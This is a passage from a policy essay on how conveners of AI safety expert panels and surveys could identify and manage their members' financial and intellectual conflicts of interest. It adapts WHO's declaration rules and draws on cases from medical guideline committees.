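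Some support comes as computing power. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing worth $250 million over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. WHO's form counts gifts in kind as research support if they are worth more than $1,000 in total. Most computing credits would therefore qualify. The form also covers support for the expert's research unit, so a doctoral student would declare a supervisor's credits.

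WHO's definition of a "commercial entity" includes research institutions that get a significant part of their funding from companies with an interest in the subject, though WHO doesn't specify how much is significant. A nonprofit laboratory funded mainly by grants from AI developers would therefore count as commercial, and its staff would declare their salaries.

Early or privileged access to a model has no market price, so a form built around dollar amounts won't capture it. But an organisation that tests unreleased models needs access to do its work, and the developer can usually withdraw it. METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has used free access and computing credits from them. Declining fees removes one conflict, but the evaluator still depends on developers for access.

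Outside evaluators also depend on the developer's staff, and an evaluator who fears losing contacts inside a company has a reason to go easy on it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, and that they warned this could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and working with independent experts. Their account needs some caution because they are in a dispute with the company, but evaluators have this incentive even if the researchers are wrong about the effect of their dismissals.

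### Donors who own shares in developers

Several of the field's main donors were early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first large funding round, according to the company's announcement, *Anthropic raises $124 million to build more reliable, general AI systems* (2021). The other investors included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic). Tallinn and Moskovitz now pay for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz is a main donor to Coefficient, and Schmidt co-funds Schmidt Sciences, which gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025. It is unclear how much Anthropic stock any of them still holds.

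Coefficient evidently sees such holdings as a problem. In October 2026 it said that it and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep their AI policy grants independent of any financial interest in companies that policy would affect. This practice doesn't necessarily cover shares that the donors own personally.

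The OpenAI Foundation's conflict is more direct because its wealth is largely a stake in one developer, OpenAI. An OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs its programme on AI resilience, which covers the safety of AI models as well as biological and cyber threats. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients, so for now a convener has to learn about these grants from the experts who receive them.

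Anthropic's staff could become an even larger source of money. The company's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy* page cites an estimate of $27 billion to $76 billion in expected Anthropic-linked giving by people aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. The estimate assumes Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. The wiki is machine-made, and the estimate depends on pledges that people may not keep, but a tenth of the lower figure would still be more than the total of about $1.85 billion in 2026 giving on Manifund's list.

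As a result, a nonprofit researcher with no shares and no developer grant might still hope that Anthropic's share price rises, because the field's future funding could depend on it. So many people share this interest that individual declarations would reveal little. A convener could instead describe it once in the published report.

An assessor also needs to know what a donor funds and campaigns for, because it is hard to predict from the donor's shares alone which answers the donor would prefer. Jaan Tallinn has invested in Anthropic, but his stated funding priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches, which could all reduce the value of an AI company. A researcher who relies on his money has more reason to support those measures than to protect Anthropic's share price.

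### Confidentiality terms, partners and future jobs

Some contracts limit what an expert can say. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements promising never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. While such an agreement is in force, a survey convener can't tell whether a former employee's mild answer is sincere.

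The agreement may also forbid the expert to mention that it exists. Under WHO's form, experts who can't give the details of an interest must still declare that a conflict may exist, and WHO may then exclude them from the work. An AI survey could adopt the declaration requirement and ask for a plain "yes" if any agreement restricts what the expert may say about a developer.

A partner's job is easier to declare. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026), a column on Anthropic, begins "My fiancé works at Anthropic." In WHO's form, "you" means the expert, their partner and their children, so someone in Newton's position would enter the partner's salary and shares alongside their own. This is important because the field is small, and a researcher at an independent institute may well live with an engineer at an AI developer.

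Future jobs are harder to handle, and WHO's documents differ on them. Its handbook tells experts to declare planned activities, while its guidelines for assessing declarations say that interests that do not yet exist are not conflicts. The handbook's approach suits AI better because researchers often move between employers. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. Google DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months (Fortune, 2025). A researcher surveyed during such a gap could truthfully report having no job at a developer, despite already having the next one lined up.

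It is sensible to ask experts about specific steps towards working for a developer or receiving its funding, such as an application, an interview, an offer or talks about funding. Declaring only that they might work for a developer one day would be pointless, because that is true of almost any talented young researcher.

### Whether resignation ends a conflict

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training models, there and at OpenAI. Newton reports that the post announcing his resignation drew 159 million views. A month later Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). If many people follow that advice, conveners will have access to more experts who have inside knowledge of developers but no longer work for them.

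An expert who resigns no longer has a salary or a manager to please, but may still have shares, confidentiality duties or friendships with former colleagues. WHO counts any interest from the previous four years as current, so Coxon's job at Anthropic would remain a current interest until September 2030. Four years seems too long for someone who has sold every share and too short for someone who keeps millions of dollars' worth beyond that. Shares should count for as long as the expert holds them.

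Leaving a company can also create interests. A dismissed employee may have a grievance or a legal claim against the company, and a researcher who resigns in protest may need a grant from a donor who supports the protest. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that employs safety researchers and could hire some of those who leave. This gives him a small institutional interest in his advice, though it hardly explains why he gave it.

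People who publicly warn about a company while holding its shares are arguing against their own financial interest, which is a reason to take their warnings more seriously. They still have a conflict of interest, because a conflict is defined by a person's circumstances, but any bias from the shares should make their warnings milder.

Employees who follow Bengio's advice and leave will tend to be more worried than those who stay. A survey that replaced current employees with former ones would therefore probably report higher estimates of risk, even if money had no effect on anyone's answers. The convener should ask for dates of employment and report the two groups separately if both are large enough.

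### WHO's severity criteria and thresholds

After listing an expert's interests, WHO staff judge how serious each conflict is. The handbook gives six criteria, adapted from the Institute of Medicine's 2009 report. Three concern how likely the interest is to influence the expert:

- **Value of the secondary interest:** a larger payment is more worrying, though even small gifts can change behaviour.
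- **Scope of the relationship:** years of employment count for more than one paid talk.
- **Extent of discretion:** a chair can do more damage than an ordinary member.

The other three concern how much harm a biased result could do:

- **Value of the primary interest:** bias matters more when the advice affects survival or quality of life.
- **Scope of the consequences:** bias matters more when the advice affects more people.
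- **Extent of accountability:** independent review of the result lowers the risk.

Most of these criteria describe the exercise or the expert's role in it. A convener can settle the three criteria about harm once, before looking at any names, and every ordinary member will have the same discretion. Only the value of the interest and the scope of the relationship need a separate judgment for each person, so the method is practical even for a fairly large panel.

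Conflicts of interest in AI safety will usually rate high on the harm criteria, because advice about catastrophic risk could affect nearly everyone and anonymous surveys offer little accountability. A convener should therefore be concerned about smaller interests than would matter for a panel on hay fever tablets.

WHO staff then carry out a "balancing test", weighing the size of the interest and its likely influence against the measures available to protect the decision. They consider what the expert would contribute and whether others could do the job. They can also ask whether a well-informed "reasonable person on the street" would think the work tainted. WHO's rules therefore allow staff to take scarce expertise into account, but that scarcity doesn't reduce the conflict.

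WHO also uses two monetary thresholds, $5,000 and $1,000. Experts must declare investments worth more than $5,000, and the handbook bars anyone from a panel if they own more than $5,000 of shares in a company whose product is under consideration. The $1,000 threshold applies only to in-kind research support, such as equipment or paid travel. Experts must declare research grants of any size.

The handbook applies the $5,000 threshold to each interest separately, while the form applies it to investments "overall", so an expert with $3,000 in each of two relevant companies would declare them on the form but not under the handbook. A convener should apply the threshold to the total, which makes it harder to avoid declaring a holding by splitting it.

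WHO uses these thresholds for convenience, and admits that no evidence supports any particular threshold and that far smaller amounts can influence people. It also found no data to justify treating money paid to an expert's institution as less serious than money paid to the expert. The figures may change, because WHO was updating the handbook in 2025, according to its *Guidelines Review Committee* page.

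For AI, $5,000 is a tolerable threshold for declaring an interest but a poor measure of its severity. It puts an academic with $6,000 of Microsoft shares in the same category as a developer's early employee with $20 million. Bands would distinguish the two: under $5,000, $5,000 to $100,000, $100,000 to $1 million, and over $1 million. These cut-offs are as arbitrary as WHO's, but they give the assessor much more information without requiring anyone to reveal an exact sum.

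### Three invented experts

Suppose a 15-member panel is advising a government on whether to require developers to delay each new model until an outside body has tested it. The convener is considering three people as ordinary members.

The first is an engineer who has worked for a frontier developer for three years and owns $2 million of its shares. If the rule reduced the share price by 5%, the engineer would lose $100,000, which is 20 times WHO's threshold. The relationship is long, close and ongoing. Under WHO's handbook, the shares alone would keep the engineer off the panel. If the engineer sold them, the job would still be a conflict, and WHO could restrict or exclude the engineer because of it.

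The second is a tenured professor with a two-year, $600,000 grant from the same developer and $80,000 of computing credits. None of this goes to the professor personally, but the grant pays two of the laboratory's five doctoral students and is up for renewal next year. WHO would consider limiting the professor's role. The renewal is the most worrying detail because the developer will decide on it while the panel is working. A completed grant with no prospect of another would be a milder conflict.

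The third is a researcher at a nonprofit that gets 70% of its budget from one foundation, whose founder owns a large stake in the developer. The researcher owns no shares and has never taken company money. WHO's lists of interests that exclude or restrict an expert don't include this situation, so a convener who relied on them would probably accept the researcher without restrictions.

The result is different under the severity criteria. If the foundation withdrew, the researcher would probably lose their job, whereas the professor would lose some students but keep a salary. The nonprofit researcher's conflict could well be the more serious of the two, depending on the foundation. The pressure is slight if the foundation has never taken a position on testing rules and awards five-year grants. But if it is campaigning for the rule and renews its grants every year, the researcher has a strong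 reason to vote in favour, even though one might expect the opposite from the founder's shares.

| | Engineer | Professor | Nonprofit researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the interest | $2 million in shares, plus salary | $680,000 for the laboratory, none for the professor | Salary, with 70% of the employer's budget from one donor |
| Relationship | Three years, full-time, continuing | Two years, renewal due during the panel | Depends on how often the foundation renews |
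| Answer that would help the expert | Against the rule | Probably against the rule | Whatever the foundation favours |
| WHO's lists | Exclude | Consider restricting | Not mentioned |
| Severity | High | Moderate, because of the renewal | Low to high, depending on the foundation |

In a survey of several hundred people, each of the three would have far less influence on the result. Their interests would be the same, though, and the convener would need the same information to see whether many respondents shared one of them.

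### Questions for the form

Specific questions about facts work better than "Do you have any conflicts of interest?", which, like the UN panel's rule, leaves experts to judge their own conflicts. The list below adapts WHO's form to the ties found in AI safety. As in that form, "you" includes your partner and children. The questions cover the past four years unless they state another period.

1. Which AI developers, or organisations working on AI, have employed you or paid you for consulting, testing, writing or speaking? Give dates. If the money originally came from an AI developer, name it.
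2. Have you owned shares, options or other stakes in an AI developer, or in a company that depends heavily on AI, such as a chipmaker? Name the company, choose a band for the highest value and give the year you sold, if you have.
3. Have you pledged any of those shares to charity?
4. Have you or your research group received grants, fellowships, equipment or computing credits from a developer, directly or through a shared fund? What part of the group's budget do they make up?
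5. Does your current work depend on access to models or information that a developer could withdraw?
6. Which donors provide more than a fifth of your employer's budget? As far as you know, do any of them own a large stake in a developer?
7. Does any agreement, of whatever date, limit what you can say about a developer? If you can't describe it, just answer "yes".
8. Are you applying for a job, grant or investment from a developer or a major funder of AI safety, or discussing one? Do you expect to within a year?
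9. Are you in a dispute with a current or former employer in AI?
10. Could anything else lead a reasonable person to question your independence?

These questions cover financial and institutional ties. Whether experts should also declare published opinions and research programmes is a separate question. WHO assumes that an interest is significant if the expert leaves out its value. A convener could do the same, which would give experts with small holdings a reason to choose a value band.

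Four years is a reasonable look-back period for jobs, fees and grants. A form completed in December 2026 would go back to the weeks after ChatGPT's release, so it would cover most of the time developers have had large sums to spend. The EU's scientific panel asks about five years, and the extra year does little harm. A longer period would mostly add old student jobs and expired grants, and people fill in tedious forms carelessly. The limit need not apply to shares an expert still owns or agreements still in force.

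A panel of 15 can reasonably answer all ten questions. For an anonymous survey, the convener could keep questions 1, 2, 4 and 8 and offer broad categories as answers, so that respondents' ties don't identify them. Those four questions would still reveal interests that an affiliation doesn't show, such as the professor's credits or a former engineer's shares.

### Checking the answers

In the United States, drug and device companies must report most payments to doctors, and the government publishes them in a searchable database called Open Payments. Anyone can check a panel member's declaration against it. AI has no such register, so a convener has to combine weaker checks.

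WHO's guidelines describe several checks that need no register. Staff review the expert's curriculum vitae, search the internet, and look at declarations the expert made for earlier meetings of the same department. WHO also publishes the names and short biographies of proposed advisers and gives the public at least two weeks to report interests or biases. If something relevant turns up, staff discuss it with the expert, who corrects the form. WHO treats public comments as confidential and puts them to the expert before acting, which makes sense because some could be malicious.

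A convener in AI safety could search the following:

- the acknowledgements and funding statements in the expert's recent papers, which often name grants and computing credits
- grant lists from funders such as Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- US tax filings, in which private foundations list their grants
- company registers, for directorships and some shareholdings
- professional profiles, for dates of employment

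Judging by the NICE audit, the first of these would be the most productive. Grant lists have large gaps, so a missing entry doesn't show that an expert has no grant. According to Manifund, Coefficient's public database leaves out a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a safety laboratory.

Because these searches take time, a convener could run full searches on a panel's chair and members but check only a random tenth of the named participants in a larger study. If the sample turned up many undeclared interests, the convener could extend the search or publish the error rate with the results. If a survey doesn't record names, the convener can't check the answers and should say so in the report.

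Shares in private companies are the hardest interest to verify, because outsiders usually can't see who owns them. The convener could ask the few people in senior roles for a statement from their broker or employer, and let them black out the amounts. For everyone else, a signed declaration and a penalty for false answers may have to be enough. WHO warns experts that they may lose future appointments if their form is incomplete. The convener of a single survey can't make that threat, but the main AI safety conveners could if they agreed to share confirmed cases of serious omissions.

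## Whether opinions and research programmes count as conflicts

A declaration form that covers jobs, shares and grants does not record what an expert has argued in public or spent a career studying. Medical organisations disagree about whether it should. *Policies on Conflicts of Interest in Health Care Guideline Development* (Morciano, Basevi and colleagues, 2016) compared the policies of 19 guideline developers. Australia's national medical research council counted "a strong position or prejudice" as a potential conflict, while four of the 19 policies did not specify which non-financial interests they covered. If a published view disqualified experts in AI safety, a convener would have almost no senior experts left to consult.

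### The case for treating them like money

*The vexing problem of guidelines and conflict of interest* (Guyatt, Akl and colleagues, 2010) proposed a conflict policy for the American chest physicians' guideline on antithrombotic drugs, which prevent blood clots. The policy would give intellectual and financial conflicts equal emphasis, according to a summary by Science Codex, and would bar experts with an important conflict of either kind from developing the recommendation it affected.

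A researcher who has spent ten years on a trial will dislike voting that it proved little. *Should we try to manage non-financial interests?* (Wiersma, Kerridge and colleagues, 2018) adds that money is often not the main attraction even when a company is paying. A well-paid doctor who joins a drug company's advisory board may get $1,000 or a free flight, but the invitation also brings status and the feeling of contributing to important research.

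In *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important*, Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues counted the financial and intellectual conflicts that authors disclosed for each of 431 recommendations in the chest physicians' guideline. Only a "primary" conflict, not a "secondary" one, barred an author from voting on a recommendation. Of 102 authors, 37 (36%) had a primary intellectual conflict but no primary financial one on at least one recommendation. A policy covering only financial conflicts would have let them vote on those recommendations.

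These conflicts affected 63 recommendations, or 14.6% of the total. The median number of primary intellectual conflicts per author was zero, and the maximum was 32. Because conflicts were judged separately for each recommendation, an expert could lose the vote on a few and still contribute to the others.

The count measures only how often the rule applied, so it is not evidence that any of the 37 would have voted badly. Guyatt and Akl worked on both the proposal and the count, which is itself an intellectual conflict.

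Brems, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines*, checked panel members' publications instead of relying on their declarations. They counted an intellectual conflict for anyone who had written a study that the guideline reviewed, an editorial for or against one of its recommendations, or an earlier guideline on the subject. In 39 heart and lung guidelines from 2018 and 2019, 473 of 737 authors (64%) met at least one criterion. The figure was 71% for clinical specialists and 14% for methodologists. None of the guidelines recorded anyone stepping aside because of an intellectual conflict.

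An intellectual conflict can do harm even if it biases nobody. In 2017 American heart specialists published a guideline that would have doubled the number of people under 45 diagnosed with high blood pressure. The main US society of family doctors refused to endorse it, largely because of the panel's intellectual conflicts. Brems and colleagues point out that if the guideline was right, patients may have suffered because their doctors did not trust it.

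Direct evidence of bias from opinions or research programmes is scarce, and Brems and colleagues called the effect on recommendations unknown. They relied on parallels from elsewhere in medicine, such as researchers who still believe claims that later studies have contradicted. The evidence on financial conflicts has many flaws, but there is much more of it.

### The case against

In 2005 a Scottish judge ruled for Imperial Tobacco in a lawsuit over smoking. The company had paid its expert witnesses well, while the other side's experts had worked for free. The judge thought the unpaid experts were more biased because they had devoted their careers to the research.

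Bero and Grundy (2016) argue in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* that calling every belief a conflict makes conflicts look unavoidable, so institutions disclose them all and stop trying to remove the ones they could. They add that this broad definition draws attention away from company money, which can distort a whole body of research.

They propose three tests for telling a conflict of interest from an ordinary interest. First, a person could in principle get rid of a conflict, for example by selling shares, but could not get rid of their training. Second, a conflict pushes judgment in a consistent direction. Third, its influence can spread well beyond one person, as when a sponsor pays for dozens of studies. A conflict need not be financial. For example, a scientist who reviews a grant application from a former student has a conflict, although its effects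 rarely go beyond that one decision.

Bero and Grundy also worry about who gets excluded. *When is a point of view a conflict of interest?* (Lenzer, 2016) describes several cases at the FDA. In one, from 2009, the agency withdrew its invitation to Sanjay Kaul, a cardiologist who had found safety problems with the drug prasugrel, two days before a committee met to consider the drug. The manufacturer, Eli Lilly, had phoned to complain of his "intellectual bias". A senior official denied that the call was the reason and said the mistake had been failing to check for such bias earlier.

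Two years later the FDA let Sidney Wolfe, of the consumer group Public Citizen, speak but not vote on the contraceptive Yaz, because he had reviewed its safety data and recommended against using it. Five people with current or pending ties to the manufacturer stayed on the panel. The panel voted 15 to 11 that the benefits exceeded the harms, and the result would have been reversed without the members who had financial conflicts.

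All the experts in Lenzer's examples were critics of a product or its maker. The FDA did not answer when asked whether it had ever excluded a supporter, and it keeps the names of excluded experts confidential, so the public cases may not be typical. But they show how a company could use such a rule. An AI developer, for example, might complain that a researcher who had exposed a dangerous flaw in its model was too biased to sit on a model safety panel. Her opinion of the model would be based on her evidence, and the panel would lose that evidence if it excluded her.

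For *Conflict of interest as ethical shorthand* (2020), Grundy, Mayes and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had written about non-financial conflicts and studied 20 policies. They found that policies did not always distinguish evidence-based beliefs from other beliefs. The US Preventive Services Task Force, for example, asks members to disclose "strongly held beliefs". One member disclosed such beliefs about prostate cancer, along with publications and grants, and had to stay out of all work on the disease. The public record did not specify the beliefs.

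Marc Rodwin, a professor of health law who argued against Wiersma and colleagues in their exchange, thinks that including intellectual conflicts stretches the term "conflict of interest" too far. The term comes from the law on people entrusted to act for others. That law regulates their financial interests and divided loyalties but does not treat every source of bias as a conflict. He adds that researchers' opinions are visible in their publications, where other researchers can criticize them, while their finances are often hidden.

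### Replies, and WHO's middle course

Bero and Grundy's tests work poorly for a researcher whose own study is under review. One test counts an interest as a conflict only if the person can remove it, and she cannot un-publish her study, so by that test she has no conflict. But an interest she cannot remove is no less likely to bias her. If anything, the case for recusal is stronger, because she cannot end the conflict by selling something or resigning.

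The test of direction has a similar weakness. Bero and Grundy are right that ambition in general has no fixed direction, since climate scientists and climate-change deniers have both become famous. But a convener assesses a particular person, and it is not hard to guess which way she will lean when judging her own trial.

Brems and colleagues accept that "non-financial conflict" is too broad a term. They would define intellectual conflicts by what people have published, which anyone can check, rather than by their beliefs. Wiersma and colleagues share the concern about the FDA's exclusions but reply that declaring an interest need not lead to exclusion. Two of them helped write *Understanding “interests”*, which points out that Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham recognised motives other than money. That is a fair answer to Rodwin's history of the term, but a convener can't learn what to do from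 either history.

The two sides disagree less about practical rules than about the word "conflict". Bero and Grundy want panels to include contrasting opinions, with each member writing a short statement of their background and how it might influence them. Brems and colleagues want recusal mainly for members who would be reviewing their own studies, and the main disagreement is about how to treat those members. *Saudi Critical Care Society clinical practice guidelines*, on preventing blood clots after injury, took the stricter approach and barred anyone who had led directly relevant research from voting on the recommendation.

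WHO takes a middle position, and its handbook describes non-financial conflicts as ubiquitous and "not inherently bad". Staff usually manage a financial conflict by restricting the person who has it, but they can also manage an intellectual conflict by choosing members who disagree with each other and adding people such as programme managers and patients. They exclude anyone who is severely attached to a view or whom the rest of the group cannot balance. A methodologist also helps by referring members back to the evidence, but this safeguard is weaker in AI safety, where there is little evidence on many questions.

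### Experts who rate their own research areas

In the research priorities survey by O'Brien and colleagues, experts answered questions about the areas they knew, which were also the areas where they had the most to gain. It is hard to see how else to get informed answers, since most of the people who know whether $10 million would speed up research on deceptive AI models are researchers who would spend the money.

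Whether to prefer specialists depends partly on how many raters there are. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, specialists' ratings of their own area vary by about half a point at random and are also half a point too high on average. Researchers in neighbouring areas know less, so their ratings vary by a full point, but they are not biased either way. Averaging n ratings shrinks the random error and leaves the bias untouched, so the expected squared error is

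specialists: 0.5² + 0.5²/n

neighbours: 1²/n

With one rater, the specialist does better (an error of 0.50 against 1.00). With three raters the groups tie at 0.33, and with nine the neighbours do much better (0.11 against 0.28). These numbers are invented, but whenever specialists share a bias, a survey with enough raters does better with people who know a little less and have nothing to gain.

O'Brien and colleagues hoped that assigning everyone to their own field would make any bias more uniform across areas. If specialists in every area exaggerated equally, the ranking would change little. But a researcher who depends on grants has more to gain from $10 million of new funding than a security engineer on a company salary, so the exaggeration probably differs between areas.

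The survey scored each area by multiplying its average importance rating by its average tractability rating. If four people rate an area 4 on both scales, it scores 16 and misses the published top 15. If one of the four is a specialist who rates it 5 on both scales instead, both averages rise to 4.25 and the score rises to 18.06, which would tie for ninth place.

Even a uniform bias would affect the survey's overall message. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable, which O'Brien and colleagues call a strong signal for funders. One would also expect this result from people rating their own fields.

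Some results suggest that raters did not inflate their scores to attract funding. The four people who rated access control, which limits who can use a model and how, gave it 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for what $10 million could achieve. People determined to win grants would have made the second score higher, although nobody knows whether those four worked on access control themselves.

Recusal is the right response here, as long as it covers only the expert's own area. A survey that guides funding is much like a grant committee, and even Bero and Grundy expect grant reviewers to step aside when a collaborator applies. The expert can still rate other areas and explain in writing what more money would buy.

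Recusal does not work when the whole field shares an interest. High estimates of AI risk help nearly every safety researcher's grant applications, so a survey about the size of the risk needs some respondents from outside the field.

### Advocates, sceptics and loyal employees

Applying the three tests of Bero and Grundy to four kinds of AI expert gives mixed answers:

| Expert | Can the expert remove the interest? | Is the direction predictable? | Does it reach beyond one person? | Suitable response |
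|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher rating their own area | Yes, by giving up any claim to the money | Yes, upwards | Yes, if most raters work in the area | Recusal on that area |
| Public advocate of a pause in AI development | No | Yes | Usually not, unless a donor funds many advocates | Balance on a panel, a statement in a survey |
| Public sceptic of catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Usually not, unless a company funds many sceptics | Balance on a panel, a statement in a survey |
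| Employee who believes in the employer's strategy | The job and shares, but not the belief | Usually | Yes, through everyone the employer pays | Recusal, because of the job and shares |

Suppose a panel is advising governments on whether to pause the development of more capable models. One candidate has campaigned for a pause for years, and another has written a book dismissing AI catastrophe as science fiction. Both would find it embarrassing to change their minds in public, and either could be right. WHO would appoint both, which makes sense for a group that deliberates, because each will look for flaws in the other's argument. Each should also write a position statement so that the other members know what each has said before.

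Some advocates and sceptics need stricter treatment. If a campaign group pays an advocate's salary or a developer pays a sceptic consulting fees, the rules on money apply. An advocate who drafted a proposal that the panel is considering should not vote on it, because she is in much the same position as a doctor reviewing her own trial.

A convener might treat the advocate and the sceptic unequally without meaning to, because people tend to notice bias in opinions they find unusual. Grundy and colleagues observe that one commentary wanted nutrition researchers to disclose strongly held dietary practices, but nobody asks researchers to disclose a strong commitment to Western medicine. In AI, a convener who thinks catastrophe unlikely may see the advocate as an activist and the sceptic as a sensible scientist, while a convener who fears catastrophe may do the opposite. A written rule helps if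 it covers public positions on both sides. Someone who has never published an opinion is not necessarily neutral.

Balancing opinions works badly in a survey that reports an average. Suppose advocates put the chance of catastrophe at 40% and sceptics put it at 2%. Five of each give an average of 21%, while seven advocates and three sceptics give almost 29%, so the convener's choice of mix would determine the result. It is better to invite people by a rule that ignores their opinions, such as having published at certain conferences, and to report the spread of answers as well as the average.

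Excluding people with strong opinions makes even less sense in surveys, because surveys are meant to measure opinions. Respondents can instead tick a box if they have publicly argued for or against the proposal. Readers can then see whether the result depends on people with a public position to defend.

The employee's case is simpler, because salary and shares are already reason enough for recusal from a vote on rules for the employer. Many people at frontier developers may sincerely believe that the safest course is for careful companies to build powerful AI first. They may have taken the job because of that belief or come to hold it at work, and a convener has no good way to find out which. The answer hardly matters for recusal, and asking about the belief would tempt the convener to make exceptions for people who seem sincere. If the employee later leaves and sells the shares, the belief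 will probably remain, and once the other ties have lapsed too, the convener can treat it like anyone else's opinion.

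## Choosing the funder, the chair and the members

A convener has to find money, a chair and members before anyone can recuse themselves from a vote. Funders can influence who chairs, and chairs often pick the members, so a funder's or chair's bias can bias the panel even when the other members have nothing to declare.

### Eli Lilly and the sepsis guidelines

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Eli Lilly's drug for it, rhAPC, improved survival in its main trial, but half of the FDA's advisory panel wanted a second trial before approval. The agency approved the drug only for patients at high risk of death, and sales fell far short of predictions. *Medical Guidelines and Performance Measures* (Eichacker and Natanson, 2008) reports that Lilly then hired a public relations firm. The marketing programme included the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which was meant to raise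 awareness of the disease and build momentum for treatment guidelines. It also included a message that the drug's high price was forcing doctors to ration it. A new ethics task force promoted that message with $2 million from Lilly (KPBS, *Lilly Promoted Drug Under False Pretenses*, 2006).

The campaign's guideline committee began work in June 2003 and published in March 2004. Lilly had paid more than 90% of the campaign's costs up to that point, and many participants had ties to the company. The committee gave Lilly's drug rhAPC one of its highest ratings, using a system that graded the type of evidence but did not account for how much experts disputed it. Eight months later, a supplement to the guidelines left out new trial data that cast further doubt on the drug's benefits and confirmed that it could cause serious bleeding. The campaign also put the drug in a "bundle", a set of treatments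 used to score hospitals' performance, so a hospital could have scored badly for not using it. The campaign sought to work with the body that accredits American hospitals.

At least 11 medical groups endorsed the guidelines. The Infectious Diseases Society of America refused, objecting to the way the committee had worked, the rating system and the sponsorship by the drug company Lilly. Lilly told the trade magazine MM+M that it did not believe it had played any part in the content beyond paying for the work. Even if that was true, Lilly could have influenced the recommendations without writing them, because it had paid for a guideline on a disease for which it sold a new drug and already had ties to many of the specialists who would write it. One member of the campaign's steering committee later had to correct an incomplete declaration in a medical journal. *Correction* (Vincent, 2006) listed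 grants or fees from 14 companies, including Lilly.

Most of this account comes from critics. Eichacker and Natanson wrote their original complaint with Robert Danner, who is also KPBS's source for the rationing story, so the two accounts are not independent. The main trial reported a benefit, so nobody can show that a committee with other funding would have rated the drug lower. Lilly withdrew the drug in October 2011 after a later trial found that it did not improve survival.

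The campaign has since changed its funding. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that two medical societies paid for the whole 2026 edition, with no industry support. Two of the committee's 69 members were assigned to manage everyone's conflicts, and this time the Infectious Diseases Society endorsed the result. But a society that pays for guidelines from its own funds may still get some of those funds from industry. The podcast in which the chairs present the new guidelines, Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Key Updates for the 2026 Adult Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines* (2026), opens with a message from its sponsor, Vantive, about the company's work on a form of septic shock.

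### An arm's-length funder in AI safety

An arm's-length funder has no stake in the answer and no say in how the experts reach it. Few AI safety funders meet the first condition. Developers have a stake in almost any question about their models, several large donors have invested in developers or campaign for particular policies, and governments want successful domestic AI industries. A convener has more control over whether the funder has a say in how the experts reach their answer.

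The American College of Chest Physicians accepted company money but used a firewall to separate sponsors from its guideline panels, as the National Academies described in 2009. The college's executive office raised the money, ideally from at least three to five sources, without involving the staff who produced guidelines. Panel members learned the sponsors' names only on publication. Sponsors did not know who was on the panel and could not suggest topics, attend meetings or read drafts.

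Hiding the funder's name would work less well in AI safety because there are few funders. Most experts would guess Coefficient Giving, the largest, and usually be right. Secrecy can also backfire, as it did with OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. If a convener withholds a funder's name, it should tell the experts so before they agree to take part, and the funder should get nothing that the public doesn't get.

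Eichacker and Natanson suggested a central pool of company money that no single donor controls. A pool helps when the companies want different answers, as makers of rival drugs do, so it would suit a panel comparing the safety practices of five AI developers. But it would do little for a panel on whether governments should delay new models, because all five developers would probably prefer the same answer. For that question, the convener should refuse all money from developers and look for funders who disagree with each other.

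Funders can also influence which questions a panel or survey asks. The National Academies committee warned that a group that needs industry money may propose a guideline on how to use a product but not on whether to use it. A developer might pay for a survey on the best way to test a model before release, but not for one on whether to release it. A foundation that campaigns for a pause might fund a survey about catastrophes but not one about the downsides of delay. Conveners can limit this influence by choosing the questions before they seek funding.

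A grant agreement can limit most of the funder's remaining influence. It should let the convener choose the chair and members and publish the funder's name and the amount, and it should bar the funder from seeing the results before publication. The funder should also pay in full before the first meeting, since a funder who pays in instalments can react to early drafts. These terms don't protect a convener who will need the same funder's money next year. That convener could ask a university or national academy with other sources of income to appoint the chair.

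### Why chairs face stricter rules

An ordinary member of a 15-person panel has one vote and a share of the discussion. The chair decides what the panel discusses and for how long, often helps choose the members, and usually has the most influence over the final wording. Much of the chair's influence comes before any vote, so recusing the chair from the vote wouldn't undo it.

The agenda also includes when a panel issues its recommendations. In 2006 a panel recommended raising the dose of an anaemia drug for patients with kidney disease. The drug's maker was the main funder, and the chair, the co-chair and most of the panel had financial ties to companies with a stake in the guidelines. According to the National Academies, a researcher reportedly told the panel that his trial of the same approach had stopped early and advised it to wait for the results. The panel went ahead, and its guidelines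 came out at the same time as the trial results, which showed that the approach harmed patients.

Most chairs of guideline committees used to have financial conflicts of interest. *Ensuring the integrity of clinical practice guidelines* (Lenzer, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) cites a survey in which 71% of chairs and 90.5% of co-chairs had them. Payment records show that chairs also tend to receive more money than other guideline authors. *Pharmaceutical industry payments to authors of neurology clinical practice guidelines in Japan* covers ten guidelines published between 2016 and 2020. Their chairs and vice-chairs received an average of $118,450 each from drug companies over those five years, compared with $44,593 for the other authors.

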